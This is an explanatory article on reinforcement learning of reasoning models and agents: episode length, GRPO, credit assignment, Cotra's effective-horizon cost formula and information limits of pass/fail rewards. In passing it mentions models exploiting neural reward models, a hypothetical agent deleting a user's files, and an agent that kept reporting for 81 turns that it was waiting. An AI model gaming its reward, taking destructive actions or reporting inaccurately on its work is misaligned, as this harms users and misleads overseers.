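# Episode length and training cost in reinforcement learning of reasoning models and agents since 2024

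## How reasoning models and agents are trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, some procedure grades the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make well-graded behaviour more likely. For a large language model, this usually comes after the model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus and then to imitate worked examples (supervised fine-tuning). One complete attempt, from the prompt to the final score, is called an episode or rollout. Some episodes are a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) long, while others run through a hundred rounds of editing code and running tests. Ajeya Cotra made an early prediction about how much more training a model needs as its episodes get longer in a 2020 forecast of AI progress, the "biological anchors" report. Cotra argued that the data needed for training grows in proportion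 to the "effective horizon length", the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell whether a small change to it helped or hurt.

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) showed that the model's accuracy rose steadily with more of this training. Developers had until then mostly used reinforcement learning to fit short answers to human preferences, but o1 made it a main way to build more capable models.

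### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on batches of 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each, making 512 episodes per step (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The method depends on the 16 answers differing, which they do because the model draws every token at random from a probability distribution over possible next tokens.

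Each episode then gets an outcome reward, a single score at the end. DeepSeek used a program that compared final answers with known ones for mathematics problems and ran the code against test cases for programming problems. Rewards that a program can compute without human judgment are called verifiable rewards. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe that took the existing method of learning from human preferences and replaced its reward model (a second neural network that scores answers) with a checking function. This function gives a fixed positive reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them. Checkers have weaknesses too, mostly in reading answers. To avoid this problem, *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University,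 reworded its 17,000 problems so that every answer was a whole number.

A raw score is a poor guide to what to change. Getting a question right means little if the model always gets it right, so the algorithm needs a baseline, some estimate of how well the model would ordinarily do on that task. The difference between the reward and the baseline is the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes the baseline from the other attempts at the same question:

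advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one problem and three succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the group average is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.625/0.48, about +1.29. Each failed attempt has −0.375/0.48, about −0.77. The three positive values and the five negative ones cancel exactly, as they always do, because the group serves as its own yardstick. The same arithmetic for other results gives:

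| Successes out of 8 | Group average | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | (none) |

A rare result gets the most weight, whether it is a lone success on a hard problem or a lone failure on an easy one. In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the eight full episodes add nothing to the update. Such groups are common on very hard and very easy problems. If the model solves a problem one time in twenty, eight independent attempts all fail about two times in three (0.95 to the eighth power is 0.66). All-correct groups become more common as the model improves, and in the *DAPO* run the number of problems with all answers correct kept rising. *DAPO* discards the all-correct and all-wrong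 groups and keeps sampling new problems until the batch is full of mixed groups.

The last step is to update the weights. For every token the model wrote, the algorithm computes the small change in the weights that would make that token more probable at that position, and multiplies the change by the advantage. The advantage is 1.29 for tokens from the three successful attempts, which pushes their probability up, and -0.77 for tokens from the five failures, which pushes it down. The algorithm then averages all these changes and moves the weights slightly in the resulting direction.

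Clipping limits how much one set of episodes can change any token's probability. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, updating the weights after each batch, so by the last one the model had changed since it wrote the answers. The algorithm compares each token's current probability with its probability when the answer was written, and stops pushing that probability further in the same direction once the ratio leaves a set range. With a limit of 20 percent, if a token's probability was 0.01, the algorithm stops raising it past 0.012. After the last batch, the updated model writes a new set of answers.

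When episodes differ in length, the way the loss is averaged affects how much each token counts. The original GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. *DAPO* averages over all tokens at once, which gives each token the same weight and long answers more influence overall. Training runs also set a maximum length, and scoring an answer as a failure because it reaches that limit unfinished can penalize sound reasoning for its length. *DAPO* first left such answers out of the update, which stabilized training, and then added a penalty that grows over the last 4,096 tokens before a cap of 20,480.

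### Credit assignment

Under GRPO with an outcome reward, every token in an episode has the same advantage. One of the three successful attempts above may contain a wrong turn that the model later corrected, and the update makes both the wrong turn and the correction more likely. One of the failures may be correct until a slip in the last line, but the update makes its correct steps less likely too. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused an episode's success or failure. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, gives an example from agents in which one bad tool call at turn 3 makes the attempt fail, and dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

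GRPO relies on averaging over many groups of episodes. Steps that help appear more often in successful episodes than in failed ones, so the updates that reinforce them add up, while updates that reinforce accidental steps tend to cancel. Other methods try to assign credit to particular parts of a single episode. *DeepSeekMath* also tested process supervision, in which a reward model scores every reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it. VinePPO, as Zhang describes it, returns to a point partway through the answer and has the model finish it several times from there. The share of those continuations that succeed estimates how promising that point was.

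The older approach, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the first. This network, called a value model or critic, estimates the final reward to expect from each point in the episode. If the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.2 across one line of working, PPO attributes most of the failure to that line. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic partly because it is hard to train one to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. Some recent agent training uses a critic again. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, run one episode per task and take the baseline from a critic, because a group of episodes is complete only when the slowest finishes, and agent episodes vary widely in duration. Z.ai used this kind of training for its open model GLM-5.2.

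### From a chain of thought to an agent episode

In a reasoning episode, the model receives a prompt and writes its chain of thought and answer in one continuous generation, with no further outside input. The episode ends when the answer is complete.

In an agent episode, the model alternates between writing actions and reading their results. It might write a command to open a file, which the software around the model, called the harness, executes before adding the result to the text the model reads next. The model then reads the file, writes an edit, asks for the tests to run, gets an error message, and continues until it declares the job finished or hits a limit. Hou and colleagues write the episode as a sequence of actions and observations, a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁, and so on. The model generates only the actions, so the weight update skips the observations. Their critic also skips them, linking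 the value at the end of one action directly to the value at the start of the next, so that it doesn't have to predict what a web page or a compiler will return.

The environment also has its own state, held in files, databases and running programs. The model observes only the parts it queries, and the same command may give a different result on another day. The reward is usually still a single score at the end, such as whether the repaired program passes its tests.

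In Zhang's survey, reasoning episodes are about 500 tokens long for school arithmetic and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. Agent episodes in the survey last from 10 to over 100 turns and routinely total 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. A turn is one action and the response to it.

The number of steps in an episode depends on how a step is defined. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole response to a prompt as one action, so a single-answer episode is one step long. Zhang's survey, by contrast, treats each token as an action, so the same episode is 20,000 steps long if the response has 20,000 tokens. Both definitions are legitimate, but statements about how training scales with "the horizon" can differ by a factor of thousands depending on which is used.

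### When the context window fills up

A language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In an agent episode, the window holds the instructions, the model's own writing, and all the file contents and error messages that come back. A long enough task overflows the window, and in the simplest setup the episode then stops.

The alternative, known as context compaction, is to summarize the work so far and continue in a new context. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this in training. When fewer than 10,240 tokens are left in the context window, the harness tells the model to write down what it needs to continue: the goal, the work done so far, unresolved errors and plausible next steps. The new context starts with the original system instructions, the summary and the last two turns word for word. This could happen up to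 three times per episode, so a model with a 64,000-token window could work through up to four windows of text.

Writing the summary is an action that affects the rest of the episode, because the agent loses any file path the summary leaves out. Li and colleagues kept one model as the working agent and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, ranged from 49.0 to 55.5 percent. In training they therefore give summaries the same final reward as all other segments of the episode, with no separate score for summary quality. They also reduce the advantage of early segments according to how many tokens the model wrote afterwards. Without that correction, training would treat each segment as if the final result had come right at its end.

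In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding model, and apply the final reward to every token in the chain. An early version of Composer took 170 turns to get the video game Doom running on a simulated processor, cutting more than 100,000 tokens of history to about 1,000 along the way.

### What "long" can refer to

People call an episode long for at least five different reasons, and the measures do not move together.

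| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tokens generated | Text the model itself writes, including its reasoning |
| Turns | Rounds of action and response |
| Clock time | Seconds or hours from prompt to reward, including waiting for tools |
| Context held | Text in front of the model at one moment |
| Human time | How long a skilled person would need for the same task |

A slow test suite can add an hour of clock time but only one turn. A large file adds to the context held without adding to the tokens generated. With compaction, an episode can generate several times as many tokens as the context holds at any moment. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, therefore distinguish a long-horizon task, which needs many sequential decisions, from a long-context model, which can attend to many tokens at once.

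Episodes can also be long because the agent is failing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated office where an agent had to ask a colleague for the location of some code. It sent the question to the wrong person and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting. The episode took 98 actions and 22 minutes, for a task that needed a handful of steps. The same work distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run actually reaches, because repeated errors can stretch twenty necessary operations to eighty.

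METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely quoted statistic called the task-completion time horizon in its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve of a model's success rate against those times, and uses it to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. In a separate note, METR (2026) explains that the horizon measures how much serial human labour the AI can replace at that success rate, not how long it can work independently. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. By METR's definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. The horizon describes a finished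 model's ability, so a model with a four-hour horizon may have been trained on episodes that lasted minutes.

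## What the effective-horizon concept predicts about training cost

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate when developers could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The main approach was to assume a model with roughly the computing power of the human brain, estimate the computation needed to train it, and project when that much computation would become affordable. A model of that size needs a vast number of training samples, and the cost depends enormously on how much experience goes into each one, which can be a single guessed word or a year of work. Cotra calls this amount the effective horizon length.

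### The definition

Cotra defines the horizon as the average amount of data needed to tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a change to the model is helpful or harmful. She measures it in subjective seconds, each being the processing that corresponds to a second of human thought or experience. For text, she equates the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 with about 3,000 years of human reading, or roughly three tokens per subjective second.

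In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Cotra gave examples of what might count as one data point. A language model guesses a word and gets feedback on the guess. A model plays StarCraft for ten minutes and finds out whether it won. Someone spends an hour on a college mathematics problem and then looks up the answer at the back of the book. In the longest example, an animal lives for several years and either reproduces or doesn't.

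The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's full list of things that lengthen a horizon. Besides duration, the list includes sparse feedback, feedback that is a noisy or biased stand-in for real success, actions whose consequences depend on chance, and inputs that are very rare but very important. If an agent's episodes last one minute and it deletes the user's files in one episode out of a thousand, a change that halves this failure rate will show up only after thousands of episodes. The horizon for that part of its behaviour is therefore several days.

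Frequent feedback shortens the effective horizon. A model that is learning to make coffee and gets its only reward when the cup is full has to complete every step before it learns anything. Rewarding each correct step turns the same task into several shorter ones.

### The formula

Cotra's estimate of training compute is a product:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, and H is the horizon, in subjective seconds per sample. The remaining factor, K × P^α, is the number of samples, where P is the parameter count. Cotra's central values were K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, based mainly on measurements of how language models improve with size. With α = 0.8, a model ten times as large needs about 6.3 times as many samples.

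The number of samples a model of a given size needs does not depend on the horizon H. It is the same whether each sample lasts a second or a month, so training compute is exactly proportional to H.

Cotra's worked example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. People need hours of play to get good at a new game, so she set the horizon at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would need to be somewhere between a bee and a mouse in size, with about 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ operations per subjective second. (Her printed calculation has 10¹¹ in place of P, but the result she gives follows only from 3 billion.) The number of samples is then 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 65 billion. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds and 10¹¹ operations gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which at her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar costs around $200 million.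 Changing only the horizon gives:

| Horizon | Training compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | $65,000 |
| 1 minute | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | $3.9 million |
| 1 hour | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $230 million |
| 1 week | 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $39 billion |

At the one-hour horizon the model would play for more than 7 million subjective years. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, trained on 400,000.

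Cotra considered three ranges of horizon for a transformative model. She combined whole probability distributions for all the inputs, so the compute figures below are not products of the medians.

| Range of horizons | Median horizon | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP |
| 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 8.8 hours to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP |

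Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty for these estimates. Her argument for the long end is that neural networks need far more practice than people to learn the same thing, so developers would have to train them to learn efficiently. She expected a transformative model to need about the same efficiency as a human in picking up new skills. Evolution selected animals for efficient learning over generations lasting months or years, so by analogy it might take months or years of subjective experience to tell which of two similar models learns better. She offered this as a naive default and listed many reasons why the true figure could be lower. When she released the work in 2020, in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its quantitative estimates were "very much in flux".

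### Trouble with the units

The effective horizon is defined as an amount of data, but Cotra measures it in time, and the formula uses time per sample. Converting data into time requires an assumption about how fast a person would process the same data, which is simple enough for reading but harder for a model that writes out its own reasoning. People read about four words a second but type only slightly more than one. If each token counts as a word, a 20,000-token chain of thought lasts a little under an hour and a half of subjective time at reading speed and roughly five hours at typing speed, though the model may produce it in minutes.

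At a rough conversion rate of three tokens per second, the reasoning episodes of 10,000 to 30,000 tokens that Zhang's survey describes last about one to three subjective hours, and agent episodes of 100,000 to 500,000 tokens last about 9 to 46. If one episode with one reward at the end counts as one sample, all of these lengths fall in Cotra's middle range. The kind of training that began with o1 therefore now uses episodes long enough for the formula to predict a very high training cost.

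A second difficulty is that noisy feedback lengthens the horizon under the definition, but Cotra treated noise and horizon length separately in the interview with Filan. If a trainer tells an image classifier only one time in ten whether it was right, the classifier needs more images, but it can process them all at once because no guess depends on the one before. The steps in a long dependent sequence have to be run in order. Cotra was willing to assume that the sample count, which she took from existing tasks, already included a typical amount of noise. She would not make the same assumption about sequence length because it was visibly growing. Models trained on Atari games in 2015 in effect looked about 7 seconds ahead, while models trained on Dota and StarCraft by 2020 looked 5 to 10 minutes ahead. Her approach is a sensible way to avoid counting noise twice, but it gives H a narrower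 meaning in the formula than in the definition.

It is also unclear whether the horizon is a property of the task or of the training method. A model can learn to prove theorems by predicting written proofs word by word, or by attempting whole proofs and being graded once at the end of each. The horizons of these two methods differ by a factor of thousands, even though the task is the same.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch, an institute that tracks trends in AI, tentatively concludes that the effective-horizon concept can't be used in practice to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. One reason is that horizons are hard to measure. Fitting one to a new task takes experiments at least as careful as those used to estimate scaling exponents, and even world-class teams had published exponents that were probably wrong. The alternative, reasoning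 informally about the length of a task's feedback loops, tends to overestimate the horizon. For example, someone learning to run a company gets much of the relevant feedback within hours or days, although the company's success takes years to become clear.

### A test that training runs can meet

Training logs record episodes and their cost, so a test of the concept has to use those. Let n be the number of episodes a model needs for a given improvement and c the cost of each episode, so that the total cost is n × c. If we assume for simplicity that c is proportional to episode length, then how the total cost changes with episode length depends on how n changes as episodes get longer.

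Take a model that needs 10,000 episodes of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in all. Now make the episodes ten times as long:

| Episodes needed at 10,000 tokens each | Total tokens | Rise in cost | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 300 million | 30-fold | Steeper than proportional |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 10-fold | Proportional |
| 3,000 | 30 million | 3-fold | Less steep than proportional |
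| 1,000 | 10 million | None | Flat |

Cotra's formula corresponds to the row with 10,000 episodes, where n stays fixed. On a log-log graph of cost against length, the four rows have slopes of about 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.

There are reasons to expect n to rise. Reinforcement learning estimates each weight update from a limited batch of episodes, and *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* cites theoretical results in which the variance of that estimate grows with the horizon, so that longer tasks need proportionally more samples. The effect on training compute depends on whether a sample is a single step or a whole episode. If it is a step, a task ten times as long needs ten times as many steps, which the same number of episodes already provides, and compute grows in proportion to length. If it is an episode, the task needs ten times as many episodes, each using ten times the compute, for a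 hundredfold increase overall. Longer tasks may also be harder, and when success is rare, most groups of attempts fail together and add nothing to the update.

n could instead fall if the model already has most of the skills a long task requires, or if what remains to be learned at long range is simple. More feedback during the episode would also help lower n, because an episode that yields many separate scores may carry more information as it gets longer, while one that yields a single pass or fail carries very little at any length.

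To measure the slope cleanly, an experiment has to vary only the episode length and keep the starting model, the size of the improvement and the task difficulty the same. This is hard to do outside toy environments.

The formula could be wrong about the level (the number of episodes that training takes at a given length) and still be right about the slope (how cost rises with length). DeepSeek's batches for R1 contained 512 episodes. At that batch size, a run of 10,000 steps would contain about 5 million episodes, less than a ten-thousandth of the 65 billion that the formula gives for a model with only 3 billion parameters. The formula would therefore greatly overestimate the level. But if training took 5 million episodes whether they lasted one hour or ten, the cost would still rise tenfold, as predicted. Conversely, if training took as many episodes as the formula requires at one minute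 but a sixtieth as many at one hour, the formula would be right about the level at one minute and wrong about the slope.

Developers in 2026 train on longer episodes than they did in 2024, but they also start from better models and use better algorithms. If those improvements reduce the number of episodes needed at every length, comparing a 2024 run with a 2026 run will make that number appear to rise more slowly with episode length than it would under either year's methods alone.

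A different K or α, or an error in F, changes the number of samples by the same factor at every horizon. Cotra set F partly by comparing human technology with nature's. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports an objection from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph that most of these comparisons, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Correcting F could raise or lower every estimate by orders of magnitude, but the estimates would still be proportional to H.

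### Why a pretrained model may escape the formula

The sample count K × P^α estimates how many samples it takes to set all of a model's parameters from scratch. Reinforcement learning of reasoning models instead starts from a model that has already learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of planning by predicting text, with feedback on every token. Training on long episodes then has to make useful behaviour more frequent, and the base model often already produces that behaviour some of the time.

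Cotra saw this possibility and gave a toy example. An agent has to learn to control a complicated body, and once it can move, it earns a reward only if it keeps going left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move is difficult but gives feedback at every step. Learning to go left has a horizon of 10,000 steps but is trivially simple. If N samples go to the short skill and M to the long one, the average horizon is

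(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With a million samples for moving and a hundred for choosing a direction, the effective horizon is about 2. The task appears to have a horizon of 10,000 but takes about as much training as one with a horizon of 2. Cotra thought OpenAI's Dota player might be a real example: games last about 20 minutes, but the system beat people while using a horizon of about 2 minutes, largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

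The predicted training cost depends on how skills of different lengths combine, and Cotra had heard three accounts of this. In the first, nearly all the training is text prediction, and the resulting concepts transfer to long tasks with little extra training. In the second, some minimum share of the samples must be long. If just 1 percent of them last a year, the average horizon is at least three and a half days, and that small share accounts for most of the training compute. The third is a compromise in which each longer timescale needs some fraction of the samples left over from the shorter ones. The average horizon is very sensitive to that fraction. With horizons from one second to about 32 years, using 80 percent of the remaining samples at each timescale gives an average of 15 minutes, while using 20 percent gives 4.4 years. Cotra began with more sympathy for the view that long training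 dominates and ended up very uncertain.

She also described ways to shorten the horizon, some of which resemble what developers later did. A model could imitate expert behaviour step by step. People could reward actions they expect to pay off later. A model could learn short steps of verbal reasoning, chain many together to reach a decision, and then train on the result. Skills might also generalize. For example, a model that practised arithmetic on increasingly large numbers might learn the underlying rules and then handle numbers of any size. Cotra thought it more plausible that such methods would bring horizons down to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

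*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests that the formula can still be kept if training is split into phases and the formula is applied to each one separately. Pretraining has a horizon of one token, and reinforcement learning has a longer one. The split matters for any test of the formula, because total training compute can make the horizon look almost irrelevant. Suppose that pretraining uses 10²⁵ FLOP and reinforcement learning uses 10²³. If episodes become ten times as long and reinforcement learning compute grows exactly as Cotra's formula predicts, it rises to 10²⁴ FLOP, but the total rises by only 9 percent. The effect of the horizon is visible only when reinforcement learning compute is measured separately, and it starts to matter for the whole budget when that phase is no longer small.

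### The forecast and its later assessments

Cotra thought models trained on short horizons could automate or greatly speed up more than 5 percent of paid work, including customer service, routine programming and research assistance, but she was unsure about the rest. Models do best at what they have practised most, so a language model would lose track of the logic of a long story more often than it would make a grammatical mistake. If the longer horizons were right, AI could become excellent at every task lasting a few minutes and still be unable to plan over months without training that cost thousands or millions of times as much.

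Cotra told Filan that her mind could be changed by an experiment that trained a model on many levels of a puzzle game such as Baba Is You, where good players need up to an hour for a level and get no score until they solve it. If the compute needed fits a horizon of 30 minutes to an hour, the concept holds up. If training takes much less compute, sparse rewards matter less than she had thought, and forecasts should put much more weight on short horizons. She also said that nobody had directly studied the effective horizon length. A controlled experiment on it followed in early 2023.

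The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the concept to explain why AI agents get lost in long tasks that people manage easily. Its example is Anthropic's Claude, which wandered for hours through parts of a Pokémon game that a person would finish in minutes. The group attributes this to AI training, which consists overwhelmingly of very short tasks because these are cheap and easy to grade. A developer can give a model a billion words to predict, but playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours, and there aren't that many games.

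The group's forecast, though, extrapolates the task-completion time horizon, which, as METR defines it, measures the human labour a finished model can replace. The group acknowledges that its definition differs from Cotra's. It also expects progress to accelerate as tasks get longer. People handle a twenty-year project by dividing it into stages, and the group reasons that a model that has learned to plan, organize and remember in this way should need fewer new skills to get from one year to a hundred thousand years than from a second to a day, although both are increases of roughly the same ratio. If so, training cost would rise less steeply with episode length as episodes get longer. The argument rests on an analogy with human projects, and the group offers no data from training runs to support it.

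By 2026, Cotra's original forecast for human-level AI, centred on the 2050s, looked about twenty years too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander attributed most of the error to underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed, based mainly on one study of image classifiers, that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year. The real figure was about 200 percent. Combined with growth in computing power, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold the forecast had implied. Putting the corrected numbers into a later version of the model moves its date for human-level AI to around 2030.

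Alexander thinks the choice of horizon hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest estimates cancel out and keeping only the one for hours to days barely changes the forecast. That is a fair point about dates, and faster growth strengthens it. Cotra's median compute estimates for short and long horizons differ by seven orders of magnitude. Effective compute takes almost thirteen years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year, and about seven years at 10.7-fold. But seven years is still a long time, and even if averaging keeps the forecast roughly right despite a wrong horizon, the forecast doesn't show how training compute varies with horizon length.

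Astral Codex Ten's argument for ruling out the shortest horizon is weaker. It relies on the fact that existing models already complete tasks that take people hours, but Cotra's horizon is the length of the samples a model trains on, not the length of the tasks it can do. The short-horizon hypothesis was that training on short samples would be enough to produce very capable models. A model that learned mostly by predicting single tokens and can now complete programming tasks that take people hours is, if anything, evidence for that hypothesis.

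Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of the forecast, had argued that some new method would overtake any calculation of this kind. Alexander held that nothing fundamental had changed since 2020, but a LessWrong user disputed this in a reply posted on 15 February 2026, arguing that reasoning models were such a change. According to the reply, GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last, and letting models think for longer accounts for much of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If so, a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning on long chains of thought produced a large gain in ability. That would put the level far below Cotra's formula but would fit any of the slopes, since the comparison is between generations of models and not between shorter and longer episodes.

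## How much a model can learn from one long episode

Information theory also suggests a minimum for the number of samples in Cotra's formula, which is the total amount a model has to learn divided by the most it can learn from one episode. Text prediction gives feedback on every token, but a model trained with an outcome reward may write a million tokens and receive only a single pass or fail, which looks like an extremely inefficient way to learn.

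### The information in a pass or fail

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes with probability p, the average information in the result, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 1 percent, a pass is a surprise worth 6.6 bits, but it comes once in a hundred episodes, and each failure is worth only about 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08. Dividing by episode length gives the information per token:

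| Success rate | Bits per episode | Bits per token, 10,000-token episode | Bits per token, 1,000,000-token episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 0.47 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

Success rates of 90 and 99 percent give the same values as 10 and 1 percent, respectively, because the result provides as little information when success is nearly certain as when failure is.

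One objection is that a weight update changes billions of numbers, so it ought to hold more than one bit. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) gives a short proof that it doesn't. Let S be the correct answer, τ the text the model wrote, r the reward and g the resulting update, and let I(a; b) stand for the information that a gives about b. Then

I(g; S) ≤ I((τ, r); S) = I(r; S | τ) ≤ H(r | τ) ≤ 1

The first step holds because the algorithm computes g from τ and r, and computation can't add information. The equality assumes that the model wrote its text with no knowledge of the answer, so that only the reward is informative. Several attempts at the same question give less information than their number suggests. In the toy problem behind the proof, the answer is a single symbol, so one correct attempt shows which of the others are right. Sixteen attempts, the group size DeepSeek used for R1, therefore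 give at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits.

The assumption that a model's text doesn't depend on the correct answer suits a model that guesses at random. But a model that works a problem out writes text that depends on the answer, and an agent reads error messages and test output long before any reward arrives. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, point out that a well-posed mathematics problem already determines its answer. Someone who has the question therefore has all the information, in the formal sense, and lacks only the ability to compute the answer. The one-bit limit applies to what the grader adds, not to what training can do with knowledge the model already has or picks up during the episode.

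### Ord's comparison with text prediction

Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) compares these figures with those for pretraining. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and a well-trained model that uses the preceding text needs about 3. Ord checks the last figure against rough numbers for GPT-4. A trillion parameters of about 30 bits each, trained on ten trillion tokens, give 3 bits of storage per token. This shows that the model had room for that much information, but doesn't establish that it learned it.

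Three bits per token is 30,000 times the best case for a 10,000-token episode and 3 million times the best case for a million-token one. The shorter length is realistic for reasoning models. On the AIME mathematics competition, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. The longer length is a guess based on METR's tests of OpenAI's o3, which allowed about 16 million tokens per task, including everything the model read. Zhang's survey gives 100,000 to 500,000 tokens for agent episodes, which would make the ratio 300,000 to 1.5 million.

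Ord notes that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment hardly ever is. A reward that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits this way. *sft v rl* shows that a separate pass or fail on each of T tokens could carry up to T bits, so the one-bit limit comes from the choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. Having a teacher model score every token, for example, avoids the limit.

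Ord suggests that reinforcement learning works so well despite the shortage of information because the shortage limits the breadth of what a model learns, not the depth. DeepMind's game-playing agents became superhuman at the game they trained on, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, so a better score on one benchmark used to come with improvements in many untested areas. Ord expects fewer of these improvements as reinforcement learning takes over. This is a hypothesis about what models learn, not an estimate of how many episodes a particular skill takes.

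### Two ways to lose information

The information that a unit of computation buys is a product:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

With longer episodes, a model completes fewer of them for the same computation, and with a low success rate, it learns less from each one. An untrained model guessing one token out of 100,000 learns 16.6 bits if the trainer reveals the right token, but only about 0.0002 bits on average if the trainer marks the guess right or wrong. At a success rate of one half, both kinds of feedback give one bit.

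Long tasks tend to be hard, so long episodes often come with low success rates, and both reduce the information per token. If episodes become ten times as long and the success rate stays at 50 percent, the information per token falls tenfold. If the success rate also drops to 10 percent, the total drop is 21-fold, and at 1 percent it is 124-fold. This is a reason to use a curriculum, which starts with tasks the model can already do about half the time and moves on to harder ones as it improves. A curriculum can keep the success rate from falling too low, but it doesn't reduce the loss from episode length once the tasks are long.

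### Bits about the wrong thing

The comparison with pretraining counts all the information in the text, including what is irrelevant to succeeding at the task. *sft v rl* counts only information about which attempts succeed. In a simple model where a share α of random attempts would succeed, a correct example carries log₂(1/α) bits, regardless of its length. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the example carries about 20 bits. By Ord's count, a 10,000-token solution would carry 30,000 bits, nearly all of them about phrasing and other details that don't affect the result. If half of all attempts succeed, the example carries one bit, the same as a graded attempt.

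In this analysis, the advantage of demonstrations therefore depends on how rare success is and who supplies the demonstration, but not on episode length. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a human expert's solution saves it a million attempts. But if the trainer has to find the solution by sampling from the model, obtaining those 20 bits takes about a million episodes.

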